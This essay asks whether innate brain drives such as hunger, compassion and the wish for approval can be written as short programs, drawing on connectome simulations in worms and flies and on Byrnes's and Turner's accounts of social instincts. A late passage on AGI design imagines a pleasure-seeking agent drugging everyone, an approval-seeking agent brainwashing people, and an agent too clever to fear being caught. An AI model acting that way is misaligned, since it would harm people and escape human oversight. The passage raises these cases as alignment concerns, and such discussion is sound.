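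One reason is that neuropeptides carry signals between neurons that aren't directly connected. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, and the wiring predicted the signals somewhat better, though still badly. In the clearest example, a neuron called RID excited three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection, and their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides. Some of these signals took less than a second, whereas biologists usually think of peptides as acting slowly in the background.

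*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps where neuropeptide signals could travel between the worm's neurons. It combines data on which neurons make each peptide, which have a matching receptor, and which are close enough for the peptide to reach. By a conservative estimate, peptides could link 34% of all possible pairs of neurons, or about 31,000, whereas synapses link 2.5%, or about 2,300. Only 5% of the peptide links run between neurons that also share a synapse. One pair of neuron types could communicate through 18 combinations of peptide and receptor. The map shows only possible links, many of which may have little effect.

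Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment. The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain crawls at no more than a fifth of normal speed even when free to move. The simulation also relied on assumed reaction speeds for each neuron. Peptides may matter more for rapid signals in a worm than in a mouse, where they have much farther to drift. Still, mice use slower peptide signals that a wiring diagram would also miss, such as neuropeptide Y, which sustains hunger.

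A shorter account of the worm may be enough for particular behaviours. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers only a core set of neurons involved in crawling forward and backing up. Without any stimulus, the simulated network settled into a state that favours going forward, so "crawl forward unless something triggers a reversal" is a fair first description of its behaviour.

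Byrnes similarly thinks that researchers can explain how a nervous system produces a particular, identifiable set of behaviours, but not every way it helps the animal survive. An odd property of one neuron in a worm could be an accident, or it could save the worm in a situation that arises once every five generations, and he sees no practical way to find out which. By this standard, he expects human intelligence to be easier to understand than a 100-neuron worm.

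### The fruit fly, where wiring predicts more

According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, fruit fly simulations built before the full connectome was available covered about 15% of the neurons. They inferred connections partly from which cells lay close together, and could predict little about what specific neurons do.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did much better with a model that is almost crude. It treats all 127,400 neurons as identical apart from their connections and whether they excite or inhibit. Each neuron's voltage *v* follows

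20 ms × d*v*/d*t* = −52 mV − *v* + *g*

where *g* is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds. Each synapse that carries a pulse adds or subtracts 0.275 mV from *g*. When *v* passes −45 mV, the neuron fires and resets. By these numbers, a pulse would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 was the only number that the researchers tuned. They took the rest from earlier work.

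Researchers stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulated fly brain and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, or mouthpart. The motor neuron fired in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 with shuffled connection strengths. The researchers then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did in living flies, as did four others that the model had missed.

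Of the model's 164 tested predictions, 91% were right. That figure overstates the model's predictive ability, because most of the 106 cell types tested have no effect on the proboscis, and guessing "no effect" every time would have been right for 87% of them. Excluding the cell-type test, the success rate was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one tuned number. One correct prediction was surprising. Researchers had linked a group of taste neurons to an attraction to low salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to overcome strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction.

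The success in the fly doesn't contradict the failure in the worm, because the tests were different. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a signal gets from a known sense to a known muscle, while Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of arbitrary pairs of neurons. The fly model's errors had familiar causes. One neuron it misjudged seems to depend on neuropeptides. Others inhibit their targets, which has no effect in a model where every neuron is silent until stimulated.

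Pugliese, Chou and colleagues looked for a short explanation of fly walking in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025). They used a connectome to simulate 4,604 neurons that control a male fly's front legs, switched on a neuron known to make flies walk, and removed other neurons one by one as long as the leg rhythm continued. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, the same three neurons remained. The first excites the second, and the second excites the third. After a short delay, the third inhibits the first two, and then the cycle starts again.

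Nobody had measured the firing thresholds and other properties of the simulated neurons, 18,416 numbers in all, so the researchers drew them at random for each run. The rhythm still appeared in most runs. Degeneracy makes it hard to work out a particular lobster's settings, but here it let researchers explain a rhythm without knowing the neurons' settings.

The three neurons probably don't fully explain how flies walk. In a map from a female fly, the search most often ended with four neurons, including the same two excitatory ones but a different inhibitory one. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) reports that a second team, using another method, found a five-neuron circuit that shares only one neuron with the three-neuron circuit. The three-neuron circuit also doesn't explain how the left and right legs take turns.

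### Flies with simulated bodies

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) extended Shiu's approach to 172,433 neurons and put the network in a simulated body. The researchers first tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and seven met all the criteria. That count is somewhat generous, because two of the seven, which steer the fly, would have turned the simulated body the wrong way. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input. Several of the others failed because of gaps in the map. For example, the neuron that triggers an escape jump could not drive its muscle until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand.

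In arenas with walls and sources of odour, the simulated fly reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers scrambled the wiring, so that each neuron kept its number of connections but not its partners, it reached 18%. This difference overstates the network's contribution, because a hand-written rule turned the fly according to which side smelled stronger, and the network supplied only one number, the valence, which set how strongly the fly should approach or avoid the smell. When the researchers removed the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning with 4,608 neurons in this model, the fly stopped finding food. When they then fixed the valence at 1.44 by hand, it found every source again in that test, so a single constant could replace those neurons for this task.

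The constant couldn't change with experience, though. When Minnick and colleagues paired the odour with a punishment signal that weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body, the valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33 and the fly turned away. In the unaltered network, however, punishment alone taught the fly to avoid the odour, because most of the mushroom body's main neurons fired whether or not there was a smell. The learning became specific to the pairing only after the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value.

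Realistic movement is weak evidence that a model has captured a nervous system. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs. The realistic walking came entirely from the training, and the researchers say a random network could have replaced the worm's connectome.

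They posted the study soon after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the fly uses Shiu's brain model, hand-chosen links between brain and body, and walking controllers trained to imitate real flies. Shiu, now the company's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it is not "a full blown copy of a fly".

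Eon also acknowledges that internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so a simulated fly would respond to sugar in the same way whether it had just eaten or was starving. These models work best for reflexes and so far omit most of what distinguishes a drive from a reflex. They also aren't compact. The equations take a few lines, but the table of connections in Minnick and colleagues' model has 11.75 million entries, and people have to extract the readable parts, such as a three-neuron loop.

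### Two computer chips

Neuroscientists might fail to explain a circuit because their methods are poor, even if a good explanation exists. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in 2017 in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor in early Apple and Commodore computers, and treated three video games as its behaviours. They applied the usual methods of neuroscience, such as looking for transistors that respond to a particular feature of the picture, and disabling each of the 3,510 transistors in turn. Some transistors were essential for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other games. These transistors perform basic operations that the game happens to need, so it would be misleading to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. The methods found much structure in the data but did not reveal how the processor works.

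The 6502 has a short description, the programming manual that lists what each instruction does. The experiment therefore suggests that researchers could miss a short description of the brain, or confidently write a wrong one, but not that none exists. The rules for AgRP neurons also come largely from switching cells on and off, but researchers have recorded the same cells during natural meals, and the results fit a need that the animal certainly has. A processor is also a harder case in one respect, because the game is in the software and a different program would change what every transistor seems to do, whereas an innate drive is built into its circuit.

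Adrian Thompson's 1996 chip is the opposite case, because it never had a manual. Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to configure a programmable chip, keeping and mutating the designs that best distinguished a low tone from a high one. The winning circuit used only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for the task. As Byrnes recounts, it didn't use all its transistors as on-off switches, and parts of it seemed to influence each other through electromagnetic effects or the power supply. It also behaved differently on other chips of the same model.

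This example favours Byrnes more than it first appears to, because the description of the chip's function transfers to new hardware better than the description of its mechanism. A copy of the 37-gate diagram on another chip might not work, but someone who knew only that the output should be high for one tone and low for the other could build a reliable version in an afternoon. However, we know the chip's function because Thompson chose it, while researchers have to discover the function of a group of neurons.

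Byrnes also gives a mathematical example of simple systems that nobody could explain when he wrote, which is the maximum number of 1s that a certain kind of five-state computer program can print before stopping. Mathematicians settled the question in 2024, after decades of work, so a long wait for an explanation is weak evidence that none exists.

### A pulse of milk every few minutes

The hypothalamus also has a complicated mechanism that produces a simple result. Rat pups suckle almost continuously, but their mother releases milk only in pulses, every few minutes. Before each pulse, her oxytocin neurons, which normally fire slowly and irregularly, all fire rapidly for a few seconds. Together they release enough oxytocin into the blood to squeeze milk from the glands. Physiologists struggled for decades to explain how the neurons synchronize, since they have few direct connections and none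 of them obviously triggers the others.

In 2008, Gareth Leng and colleagues published a computer model that plausibly explains how oxytocin neurons burst together during suckling. In the model, the neurons release oxytocin into the blood and also from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals. The oxytocin from the dendrites excites neighbouring oxytocin neurons, which release more. Suckling makes the dendrites release oxytocin more readily, until a chance rise in activity sets off a chain reaction. The burst uses up much of the oxytocin available for release, and the neurons can't burst again until the supply recovers.

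The program for the same reflex is very short:

```
while pups_suckle:
    wait a few minutes
    release_milk()
```

In his review of Leng's book, Byrnes asks who cares exactly how the neurons synchronise. The details might matter to a doctor treating a mother whose milk doesn't come, but nobody designing an artificial agent needs to know about the chain reaction. The short program would still be right if the neurons synchronised in some other way.

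The same neurons also have other functions. After a rat eats, they release oxytocin within the brain, which makes the animal more interested in company and sex. They can do this without triggering milk release because their dendrites can release oxytocin independently of the fibres that release it into the blood. A programmer could represent the two functions with separate variables and ignore the dendrites, but only after someone had discovered the second function. A physiologist who had studied only nursing mothers could have written a description that was short and accurate but badly incomplete.

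### Instincts without a tidy purpose

In the same essay, Byrnes expects everything useful in the cortex to have a readable explanation, but he feels "much less strongly" about this for the hypothalamus and brainstem, the regions that matter most here. He imagines an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499. Such an instinct would survive because it helped on average, but there might be no neat reason for it and no simple specification of what it computes.

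Not knowing why an animal has an instinct is a separate problem from not being able to specify what the instinct does. Only the second makes the code longer, because a rule can be short even if nobody knows the reason for it. If people could describe the instinct only by listing its response to each of the 999 situations, three such instincts would use up a 3,000-line estimate.

Byrnes wrote this before his 2022 estimate. The sensible rules he later found for AgRP neurons are some evidence against his earlier worry. But laboratories would struggle to notice an instinct that helps only slightly more often than it harms, and would find it even harder to get funding to study one.

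## Human social instincts

The drives behind compassion, friendship and the wish for approval matter most to engineers who want an AI to care about people. The rule "If a friend is sad, feel bad" seems to capture one of these drives in a single line and is often right, but it leaves out how an innate circuit could detect a friend's sadness. Most inputs to the hunger program reach the hypothalamus through hormones and nerves whose routes the genome lays down, whereas no hormone signals that a friend has had bad news.

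### The symbol grounding problem

Byrnes's essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, last revised May 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a piece of gossip. Suppose Jun tells a woman that Xiu thinks she is cute, and she is thrilled. If Jun had named Fang instead, she might have felt nothing, or felt uneasy. Both messages activate the same parts of her cortex and involve the same kinds of sounds and memories. The neurons that represent Xiu began to do so only after she met him.

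If the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes believes, its knowledge resembles a huge table of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The genome can't contain instructions to connect "Xiu likes me" to a feeling of pleasure, because nothing determines in advance which neurons will carry that meaning. The same is true of "my friend is sad". Yet innate circuits somehow respond to these learned, unlabelled concepts. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

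Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't explain much. A learning algorithm could find the neurons that mean "my friend is sad" if it had a signal marking the moments when a friend really was sad. Calories in the gut provide such a signal for food, but the source of a signal for a friend's sadness still needs explaining.

### Turner's argument

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner concludes from this problem that the genome can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and at no other time. He compares the problem to that of engineers who want an AI to value trees. Their trained network will probably contain something like the concept of a tree, but they can't write a program before training that will find it, because they don't know which connections will encode it. Turner argues that the genome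 faces the same obstacle with the cortex. He lists eleven other things he thinks no genetically specified circuit detects, including thoughts about one's family, the suspicion that someone is running a scam, and the belief that another person has higher status.

The genome can specify circuits that connect to sensory cells, such as those in the retina, because these cells develop in predictable places. Turner therefore does not object to the idea of an innate detector for cute faces that triggers a reward.

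The argument might not hold if the concept of a person formed in roughly the same place in every cortex, where an innate circuit could detect it. Turner answers that people blind from birth organise their cortex very differently yet still care about others, so either no such circuit exists or it isn't the main reason people care. He put the chance that innate circuits detect several interesting kinds of thought at about 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to the researcher Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3%. He lowered it partly because he had read about a 1950s critique of instinct theory, which traced the supposedly innate pecking of chicks to movements they make inside the egg.

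If Turner is right, the innate part of human motivation should have a short description, since it contains only rules about sensations and settings for learning. But that description would predict less, because it wouldn't mention friends or family, and anyone using it would have to work out what a person with a particular upbringing would learn to care about. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner's wider theory, estimated that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. The commenter relied on the same figure of 25,000 genes that Byrnes used for the hypothalamus, so the comment adds no new evidence for the lower estimate.

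### Ways around the obstacle

Readers proposed several solutions in the discussion below Turner's essay. One pointed out that animals regulated their bodies long before they had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it had to predict signals from the body, so whatever it learned was already tied to the older circuits. For instance, merely thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off the body's fear responses. Turner expected some of this to happen, but the dispute was about abstract concepts, and he asked for evidence that the effect extends to them.

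Another reader suggested "proxy matching", in which a crude innate detector trains a learned circuit during a short period early in life, and the learned circuit then takes over. For example, a newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing that stays nearby. This is nearly always its mother, so the chick learns what she looks like. As this mechanism would predict, chicks can also become attached to a person or even a glider. Turner replied that a chick can see its mother, so she was never inaccessible in his sense. He couldn't think of a proxy that would reliably pick out "someone is cheating me".

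One reader suggested that the genome could specify a concept by example. It might encode a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain has developed, connect a circuit to whichever neuron responds most strongly to all of them. The examples wouldn't have to define a tree exactly. Death could be specified the same way, as what follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other animals unable to act. A critic answered that cultures understand death differently, that adults often have to tell children it is bad, and that anyone with plans for next year already has a reason to avoid it. The reader conceded that fear of death might come from other fears, and expected the genome to specify only a few concepts this way.

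One proposed test is to look for a genetic variant that changes how people think about power and changes nothing else. Finding one would show that the genome has fine control over that concept, even if the mechanism remained unknown. Proving that the variant changed nothing else would be hard.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "directly". Turner accepts that the genome influences what people come to value, for example by making certain sensations rewarding. His argument about blind people is strong evidence against a circuit that checks a fixed place in the cortex, but much weaker evidence against one that learns which place to check. Byrnes's account of social instincts depends on circuits of the second kind.

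### How a brain might read someone else's feelings

In Byrnes's account, the process starts with innate detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. They are crude, like a spider detector that also responds to centipedes and can miss a spider that sits still. When one detects a person, it triggers a fast, involuntary shift in attention that Byrnes calls the social attention reflex.

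People also react to others who aren't there, which Byrnes explains with what he calls short-term predictors. A predictor receives activity from the cortex and adjusts itself whenever its output differs from an innate signal. When a spider runs across the wall, the brainstem puts the body on alert, and the predictor learns to respond to whatever the cortex was representing at that moment. The brainstem also reacts to the predictor's output, so eventually hearing about a spider behind the sofa is enough to trigger the alert. In the same way, thinking about a person can come to trigger the social attention reflex. *Social drives 1*, Byrnes's follow-up essay, notes that people feel sympathy when they merely believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away.

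A reader objected that this mechanism should teach people silly fears. For example, seeing a spider land on an old exercise bike in a dark basement should make someone afraid of exercise bikes, which the reader said doesn't happen. Byrnes thinks it does, very slightly. The bike, the basement and the lighting each become weak evidence of danger, and the fear would become noticeable only if spiders kept jumping out of exercise bikes. Many learning algorithms behave this way, but an effect too small to notice is hard to check.

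The account centres on a predictor that learns to recognise a person's own feelings. The cortex forms concepts for feelings such as pleasure, partly from interoception, the sense of the body's own state. The steering subsystem has its own innate pleasure signal. The predictor learns which of the cortex's concepts go with real pleasure by comparing them with this signal. Byrnes likens the predictor to a linear probe, a simple program that AI researchers train to find where a neural network represents something.

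This predictor must learn only while the person is paying attention to their own body. Otherwise, reading a novel could ruin it. When the hero is furious, the reader's cortex represents rage, but the reader's body is fairly calm. A predictor for anger that kept learning would learn only a weak association between the concept of rage and real anger.

When the person sees a colleague, Zoe, smiling, the social attention reflex disconnects the cortex's concepts of feelings from the person's own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, those concepts settle on whatever best fits the rest of what the cortex is representing, which is Zoe. The person has learned that smiling goes with pleasure, so the concept of pleasure becomes active, and the predictor responds as it would to the person's own pleasure. The predictor isn't learning at that moment, so it doesn't correct itself. A gate lets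 its signal through only during the reflex, so the steering subsystem can treat the signal as information about how Zoe feels.

The genome therefore has to provide a way to find "I am happy", which an innate signal can teach, and a way to tell when the same concept is being applied to someone else. It doesn't have to specify where the brain stores "Zoe is happy". If Byrnes is right, Turner's obstacle is real, but evolution got around it for feelings.

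The solution doesn't extend to other thoughts. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the hypothalamus can't respond to that fact, because it has no innate signal for saxophones. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can react directly only to what other people seem to feel, and he thinks this matches everyday experience. A sense of fairness seems harder to explain, because it appears to depend on who received what. On his account, it would have to develop from reactions to how people feel about the division.

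### Eight lines for compassion and spite

Knowing how another person feels isn't enough to make someone care, so Byrnes adds a variable in the steering subsystem that is positive for friends and negative for enemies. The reward is this variable multiplied by the other person's apparent pleasure. A friend's pleasure therefore feels good and a friend's pain feels bad. The signs reverse for an enemy, which produces spite and schadenfreude. Byrnes also multiplies the reward by arousal, a measure of how much seems to be at stake. This would explain why most people react more strongly to their boss's mood than to a neighbour's, even if both are friends.

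The proposal fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
detected = face_seen or voice_heard or touched
train(person_reader, concepts, detected)
if attention_on_own_body:
    train(pleasure_reader, concepts, own_pleasure)

if detected or person_reader(concepts):
    shift_attention(own_body, person)
    their_pleasure = pleasure_reader(concepts)
    reward = reward + friend * arousal * their_pleasure
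```

These eight lines use nine parts: three innate detectors, two trained predictors, one innate pleasure signal, one shift of attention, and the variables `friend` and `arousal`. The preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), takes 26 pages and 21 figures to explain them. The full program for AgRP neurons was more than twice as long as this one, at a little over 20 lines.

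It also leaves more out. `concepts` stands for everything the cortex has learned, much as `expected_relief` did in the hunger program. Byrnes mostly leaves the calculation of `friend` to other instincts. He suggests that someone becomes more of a friend if good things tend to happen around them, as when they share food, but he expects many other circuits to affect the variable. A programmer would have to supply all of this before the program could predict whom a person will comfort.

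The same lines also produce a second drive. When Zoe makes eye contact, turns around or says "hey", she triggers the reflex, and at that moment she is probably thinking about the person she is facing. Her pleasure is then often pleasure about that person. A brain that receives many rewards of this kind will learn to want Zoe's approval as well as her happiness. Byrnes has named the four resulting kinds of reward:

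| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: their happiness feels good | Approval: their good opinion of me feels good |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their misery feels good | Provocation: their annoyance with me feels good |

The proposal's most attractive feature is that it derives the drive for approval from a circuit for compassion, so one rule explains both drives. But everyday experience is a weak test of that rule. Byrnes used to think that people want approval in proportion to how much they admire the person giving it, and he now thinks the strength of the desire depends on arousal. He mentions his nine-year-old, who craves his parents' admiration but barely cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. This example fits the new rule well, but it also fits the old one.

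Another instinct, the desire to be feared, could reuse most of the program. A new predictor would learn from the person's own fear, and the person would get a reward when someone else showed signs of fear or submission. This needs about three more lines, plus an exception. Byrnes suggests switching the reward off when the person is also afraid. Otherwise, a man might enjoy watching his friend submit to a bully who is threatening them both.

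### Why not look away?

Readers asked Byrnes why someone who finds a friend's suffering unpleasant to think about wouldn't avoid the feeling by thinking about something else, or by deciding that the friend is fine. He agrees that people do look away, and says this is why some burn out in jobs with traumatised people and others drop a friend who always complains. For him, the puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend.

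Byrnes finds it easier to explain why people don't simply decide that the friend is happy. The cortex learns its beliefs by predicting what will happen, and rewards don't directly change them. Someone sitting at a desk in Boston can't believe they are scuba-diving off Madagascar, however much they would enjoy it. People can still talk themselves into comfortable beliefs, but only indirectly and with mixed success. One reader worried that wishing Sally were happy might activate the same concepts as believing it, and so bring the same reward. Byrnes said he doesn't think the two thoughts overlap in the relevant way. He couldn't explain why without discussing details of brain algorithms that he doesn't want to make public, so readers can't yet judge that part of his case.

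In the same discussion, a reader predicted that someone who saw no faces for months would lose their empathy, because the predictors would drift away from the concepts they had learned to detect. Byrnes doubts that his theory predicts this. Adults can still recall memories from decades earlier, so the underlying concepts may hardly change after early childhood. Long isolation could test the theory only if the theory specified how fast these concepts drift.

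### What the experiments show

Some of the best evidence about social drives concerns the wish for company. In 2016, Gillian Matthews, Kay Tye and colleagues studied dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, a region of the brainstem, in mice that had spent 24 hours alone. Isolation strengthened the connections onto these neurons, which then became more active when the mice met another mouse. Stimulating the neurons with light made mice more sociable, but the mice also avoided the place where they had been stimulated. Silencing the neurons removed the extra sociability that normally follows isolation. These results are consistent with isolation causing an unpleasant state that company relieves, as food relieves hunger. The strength of the effects also depended on a mouse's social rank.

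In 2025, Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues found a similar system in the mouse hypothalamus. One group of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus was active during isolation and promoted social contact. Another group became active during reunion and promoted something like satiety. The mice needed touch to become sated. There is therefore reasonable evidence that mice have a set point for company, since they seek more contact after going without it and less once they have had enough.

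But an animal can want company without caring how its companions feel. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes a 2026 experiment on behaviour closer to compassion. Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues found that mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. Encountering a stressed adult activated neurons in the mice's medial preoptic area, which is known for its role in parenting. When the researchers silenced the neurons that had been active during contact with pups, the mice comforted adults less. A pathway from this area to the dopamine system could increase or decrease both behaviours, and both triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens.

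This finding supports Byrnes's view that helping can be rewarding in itself and that the hypothalamus is involved. The neurons are also in the region where he first guessed the social attention reflex might be, although he is now less sure of the location. The finding doesn't show that a mouse uses its own feelings to understand another mouse's. A stressed mouse may give off a smell or sound that triggers comforting directly, without learned concepts.

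Byrnes makes the same point about rats. In one study he cites, rats helped others by choosing a particular arm of a T-shaped maze. In another, they freed trapped rats, but only those they seemed friendly toward. He notes that a happy squeak might be innately rewarding to hear, which could explain such results without his circuit. He looked for evidence on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike and found none, so rodents may have only the compassionate half.

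People can report what they feel. In 2022, Josef Parvizi and colleagues described a patient who had electrodes in 170 brain sites, including one near the ventromedial hypothalamus, where stimulation makes mice attack. Stimulating this site made the patient feel intense shame, sadness and fear, but not anger. Shame is a social emotion, so the result suggests that the hypothalamus contributes to more than bodily needs. But the result comes from a single patient, and pulses at the same site also produced responses in the amygdala, the insula and parts of the frontal cortex, so the shame may have depended on those regions. The patient's response also differed from that of mice, so a circuit's effect in one species may not be the same in the other.

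Byrnes says that his confidence falls as the argument proceeds, from "rock-solid" for the innate detectors and predictors to speculative for the particular drives. He cites no experiment that tests the later steps directly:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Innate detectors for members of one's own species | Strong, since nearly all animals have innate behaviours that they direct only at their own kind |
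| Predictors that learn to trigger innate reactions | Good for fear and food, indirect for social reactions |
| A predictor of feelings that learns only during attention to the body | No direct test |
| A brief shift of attention away from the body when someone appears | No direct test |
| A gate that marks the signal as another person's feeling | No direct test |
| A friend-or-enemy variable that reverses the reward | Rats help selectively, but nobody has found the variable |

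Byrnes suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its outputs, and testing each target. That could locate the reflex, but it wouldn't show whether the brain uses it to read feelings. To test that, experimenters could use a sign with no innate meaning, such as a blue light. They might teach a mouse that the light in a certain box means a shock for whoever is inside, then let it watch another mouse in the box with the light on. The observer might become more distressed than when it saw the light over an empty box or the other mouse without the light. If the watched mouse had never learned to fear the light, its smells and squeaks would be a less likely explanation for the extra distress. If silencing the reflex then removed that extra distress, Byrnes's account would have passed a serious test.

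### A few circuits or hundreds

The compassion circuit may explain most social feeling, or be one of hundreds that each explain a little. Byrnes says there is "a whole lot more" to social instincts than the circuits he has described. He thinks there are separate circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust, various moods, and a drive to think about other people. Each could have its own exceptions. For example, he expects the spider detector to respond to some odd pattern that has nothing to do with spiders and appears once in a hundred lifetimes. If that pattern happened to coincide with danger, natural selection would have kept the response, and nobody would think to look for it.

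The program could include many instincts and still be fairly short. Byrnes describes his detectors, predictors, attention shifts and gates as a kind of language in which evolution wrote all the social instincts. If each new instinct took four lines, as the desire to be feared does including its exception, a hundred would take 400. That would fit easily within an estimate of a few thousand lines, unless the instincts also affected each other in many ways.

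A long tail of minor instincts would be a bigger problem for predicting behaviour. Suppose the compassion circuit accounted for half of what people feel about each other, and a hundred other circuits accounted for half a percent each. Any one of the hundred could be left out with little effect, but without all of them, half of human social feeling would be missing. Circuits with such small effects would also be hard to find, and many might act by adjusting `friend` or `arousal`. For example, people may react more strongly to someone tall because a tall person could beat them up. The compassion rule could then be correct and still predict poorly, because the hundred minor circuits would determine who counted as a friend.

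The mouse experiments give mixed evidence on whether social instincts can be described compactly. Sun and colleagues found that parenting and comforting share neurons, which suggests that evolution reused a few circuits. Liu and colleagues found one group of neurons for wanting company and another for having had enough, so even a simple social need involves more than one group. None of these experiments measures how much of social behaviour a circuit explains.

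### Differences between people

A single program could describe very different people if its settings varied from person to person. Byrnes thinks compassion and the desire for approval vary fairly independently, even though both come from the same circuit in his account. He attributes this to differences in what triggers the circuit. He imagines Phoebe, who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact. Most of her social rewards come when someone is thinking about her, so she learns to seek approval more than to feel compassion.

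Byrnes suggests that many autistic people are the reverse. They may react strongly to a voice across the room but avoid eye contact because it overwhelms them, and so receive few of the rewards that teach people to seek approval. He also guesses that extraverts and thrill-seekers, whose arousal is usually low, care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. He says he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction. In principle, researchers could test both ideas by checking whether people's reactions to distant voices and to eye contact correlate with how much they help others or seek praise.

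Differences of this kind needn't lengthen the description much. Liu and colleagues found that one strain of laboratory mouse was far more sensitive to isolation than another. A programmer might represent that difference by changing one number. But if some people lack a circuit, or learn to use it in an unusual way, changing the numbers won't be enough. Byrnes plans to compare his theory with research on human personality, assuming that much of the variation in personality comes from differences in the strength of innate drives.

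### Byrnes's doubts about using these drives in AI

In notes from 2026, Byrnes considers what would happen if engineers put versions of sympathy and approval into the reward function of a brain-like AGI. He doesn't want them to copy human instincts exactly. An AGI wouldn't have a human body or childhood, so the same drives might produce different behaviour, and some human traits, such as bloodlust and teenage angst, would be undesirable in an AGI. Spite looks easy to remove, because a programmer could keep the `friend` variable positive at all times.

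Even this simple change might cause trouble. In Byrnes's account, people recognise anger in others using a predictor that learned from their own anger, so an AGI that had never been angry might not recognise anger in people. He suggests that the AGI may need a little of each major human emotion, perhaps only during training. He also suggests that engineers could instead examine the trained network and label its concepts of emotions, which evolution could not do. Both approaches would benefit from a full account of human emotions and moods, but none exists, and Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon.

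Byrnes worries more about sympathy by itself. An agent that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and drug them. A desire for approval should counteract this, because people who want approval tend to respect each other's wishes and take pride in behaving well. But a powerful agent that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes argues both sides in an imagined dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks people are honest largely because they might get caught, which would not restrain an agent much cleverer than anyone watching. The optimist replies that people also act on principle, and sometimes try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they cannot manipulate. Byrnes concludes that pride in behaving well can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires it in the right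 way.

The optimist also argues that a workable balance must exist. Extremely strong sympathy would override everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should matter without taking over. But sympathy could become strong enough to override people's wishes before it became strong enough to protect them, in which case no setting would be safe. Byrnes admits he doesn't know what the right setting would be.

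His current favourite plan is to build an AGI that takes pride in working out the truth and telling people about it, even when they don't want to hear it. He expects this plan to fail too, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

Engineers would also have to decide what counts as a person. Byrnes thinks existing machine learning could supply good detectors for human faces and speech, which would cover the first line of the pseudocode. The AGI might be as indifferent to some people as most of us are to bacteria if the detectors and the predictors trained on them were too strict, and it might spend money on the welfare of teddy bears if they were too loose.

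## Building brain-like AI without fully explaining the brain

Engineers could leave sympathy and the desire for approval out of an AGI, and Byrnes thinks it would be just as capable. He also argued in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020) that building such a machine will be much easier than explaining the brain. If he is right on both counts, engineers need only a small part of the hypothalamus's list of rules, and they could build an AGI before anyone has worked out the rules that make people kind.

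### The argument from usefulness

The essay begins with reasons to expect the brain's workings to be messy. Evolution uses any effect that helps, so a neuron that mainly passes on electrical pulses probably has dozens of side effects that some circuit relies on. A full explanation of one computation might involve stresses on cell membranes, or a simulation of hundreds of parts that can't be summarized more briefly.

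Byrnes then argues that engineers can ignore most of this. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a brain circuit does something useful, people should be able to find the regularity it exploits, see why that helps, and write ordinary code that does the same. The code only has to reproduce the useful part of the relation between the circuit's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter if the circuit's mechanism is as strange as Thompson's chip. The code doesn't have to be efficient, either. Byrnes estimates that a computer could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain, or about 200 kilowatts, before its electricity cost more than his local minimum wage.

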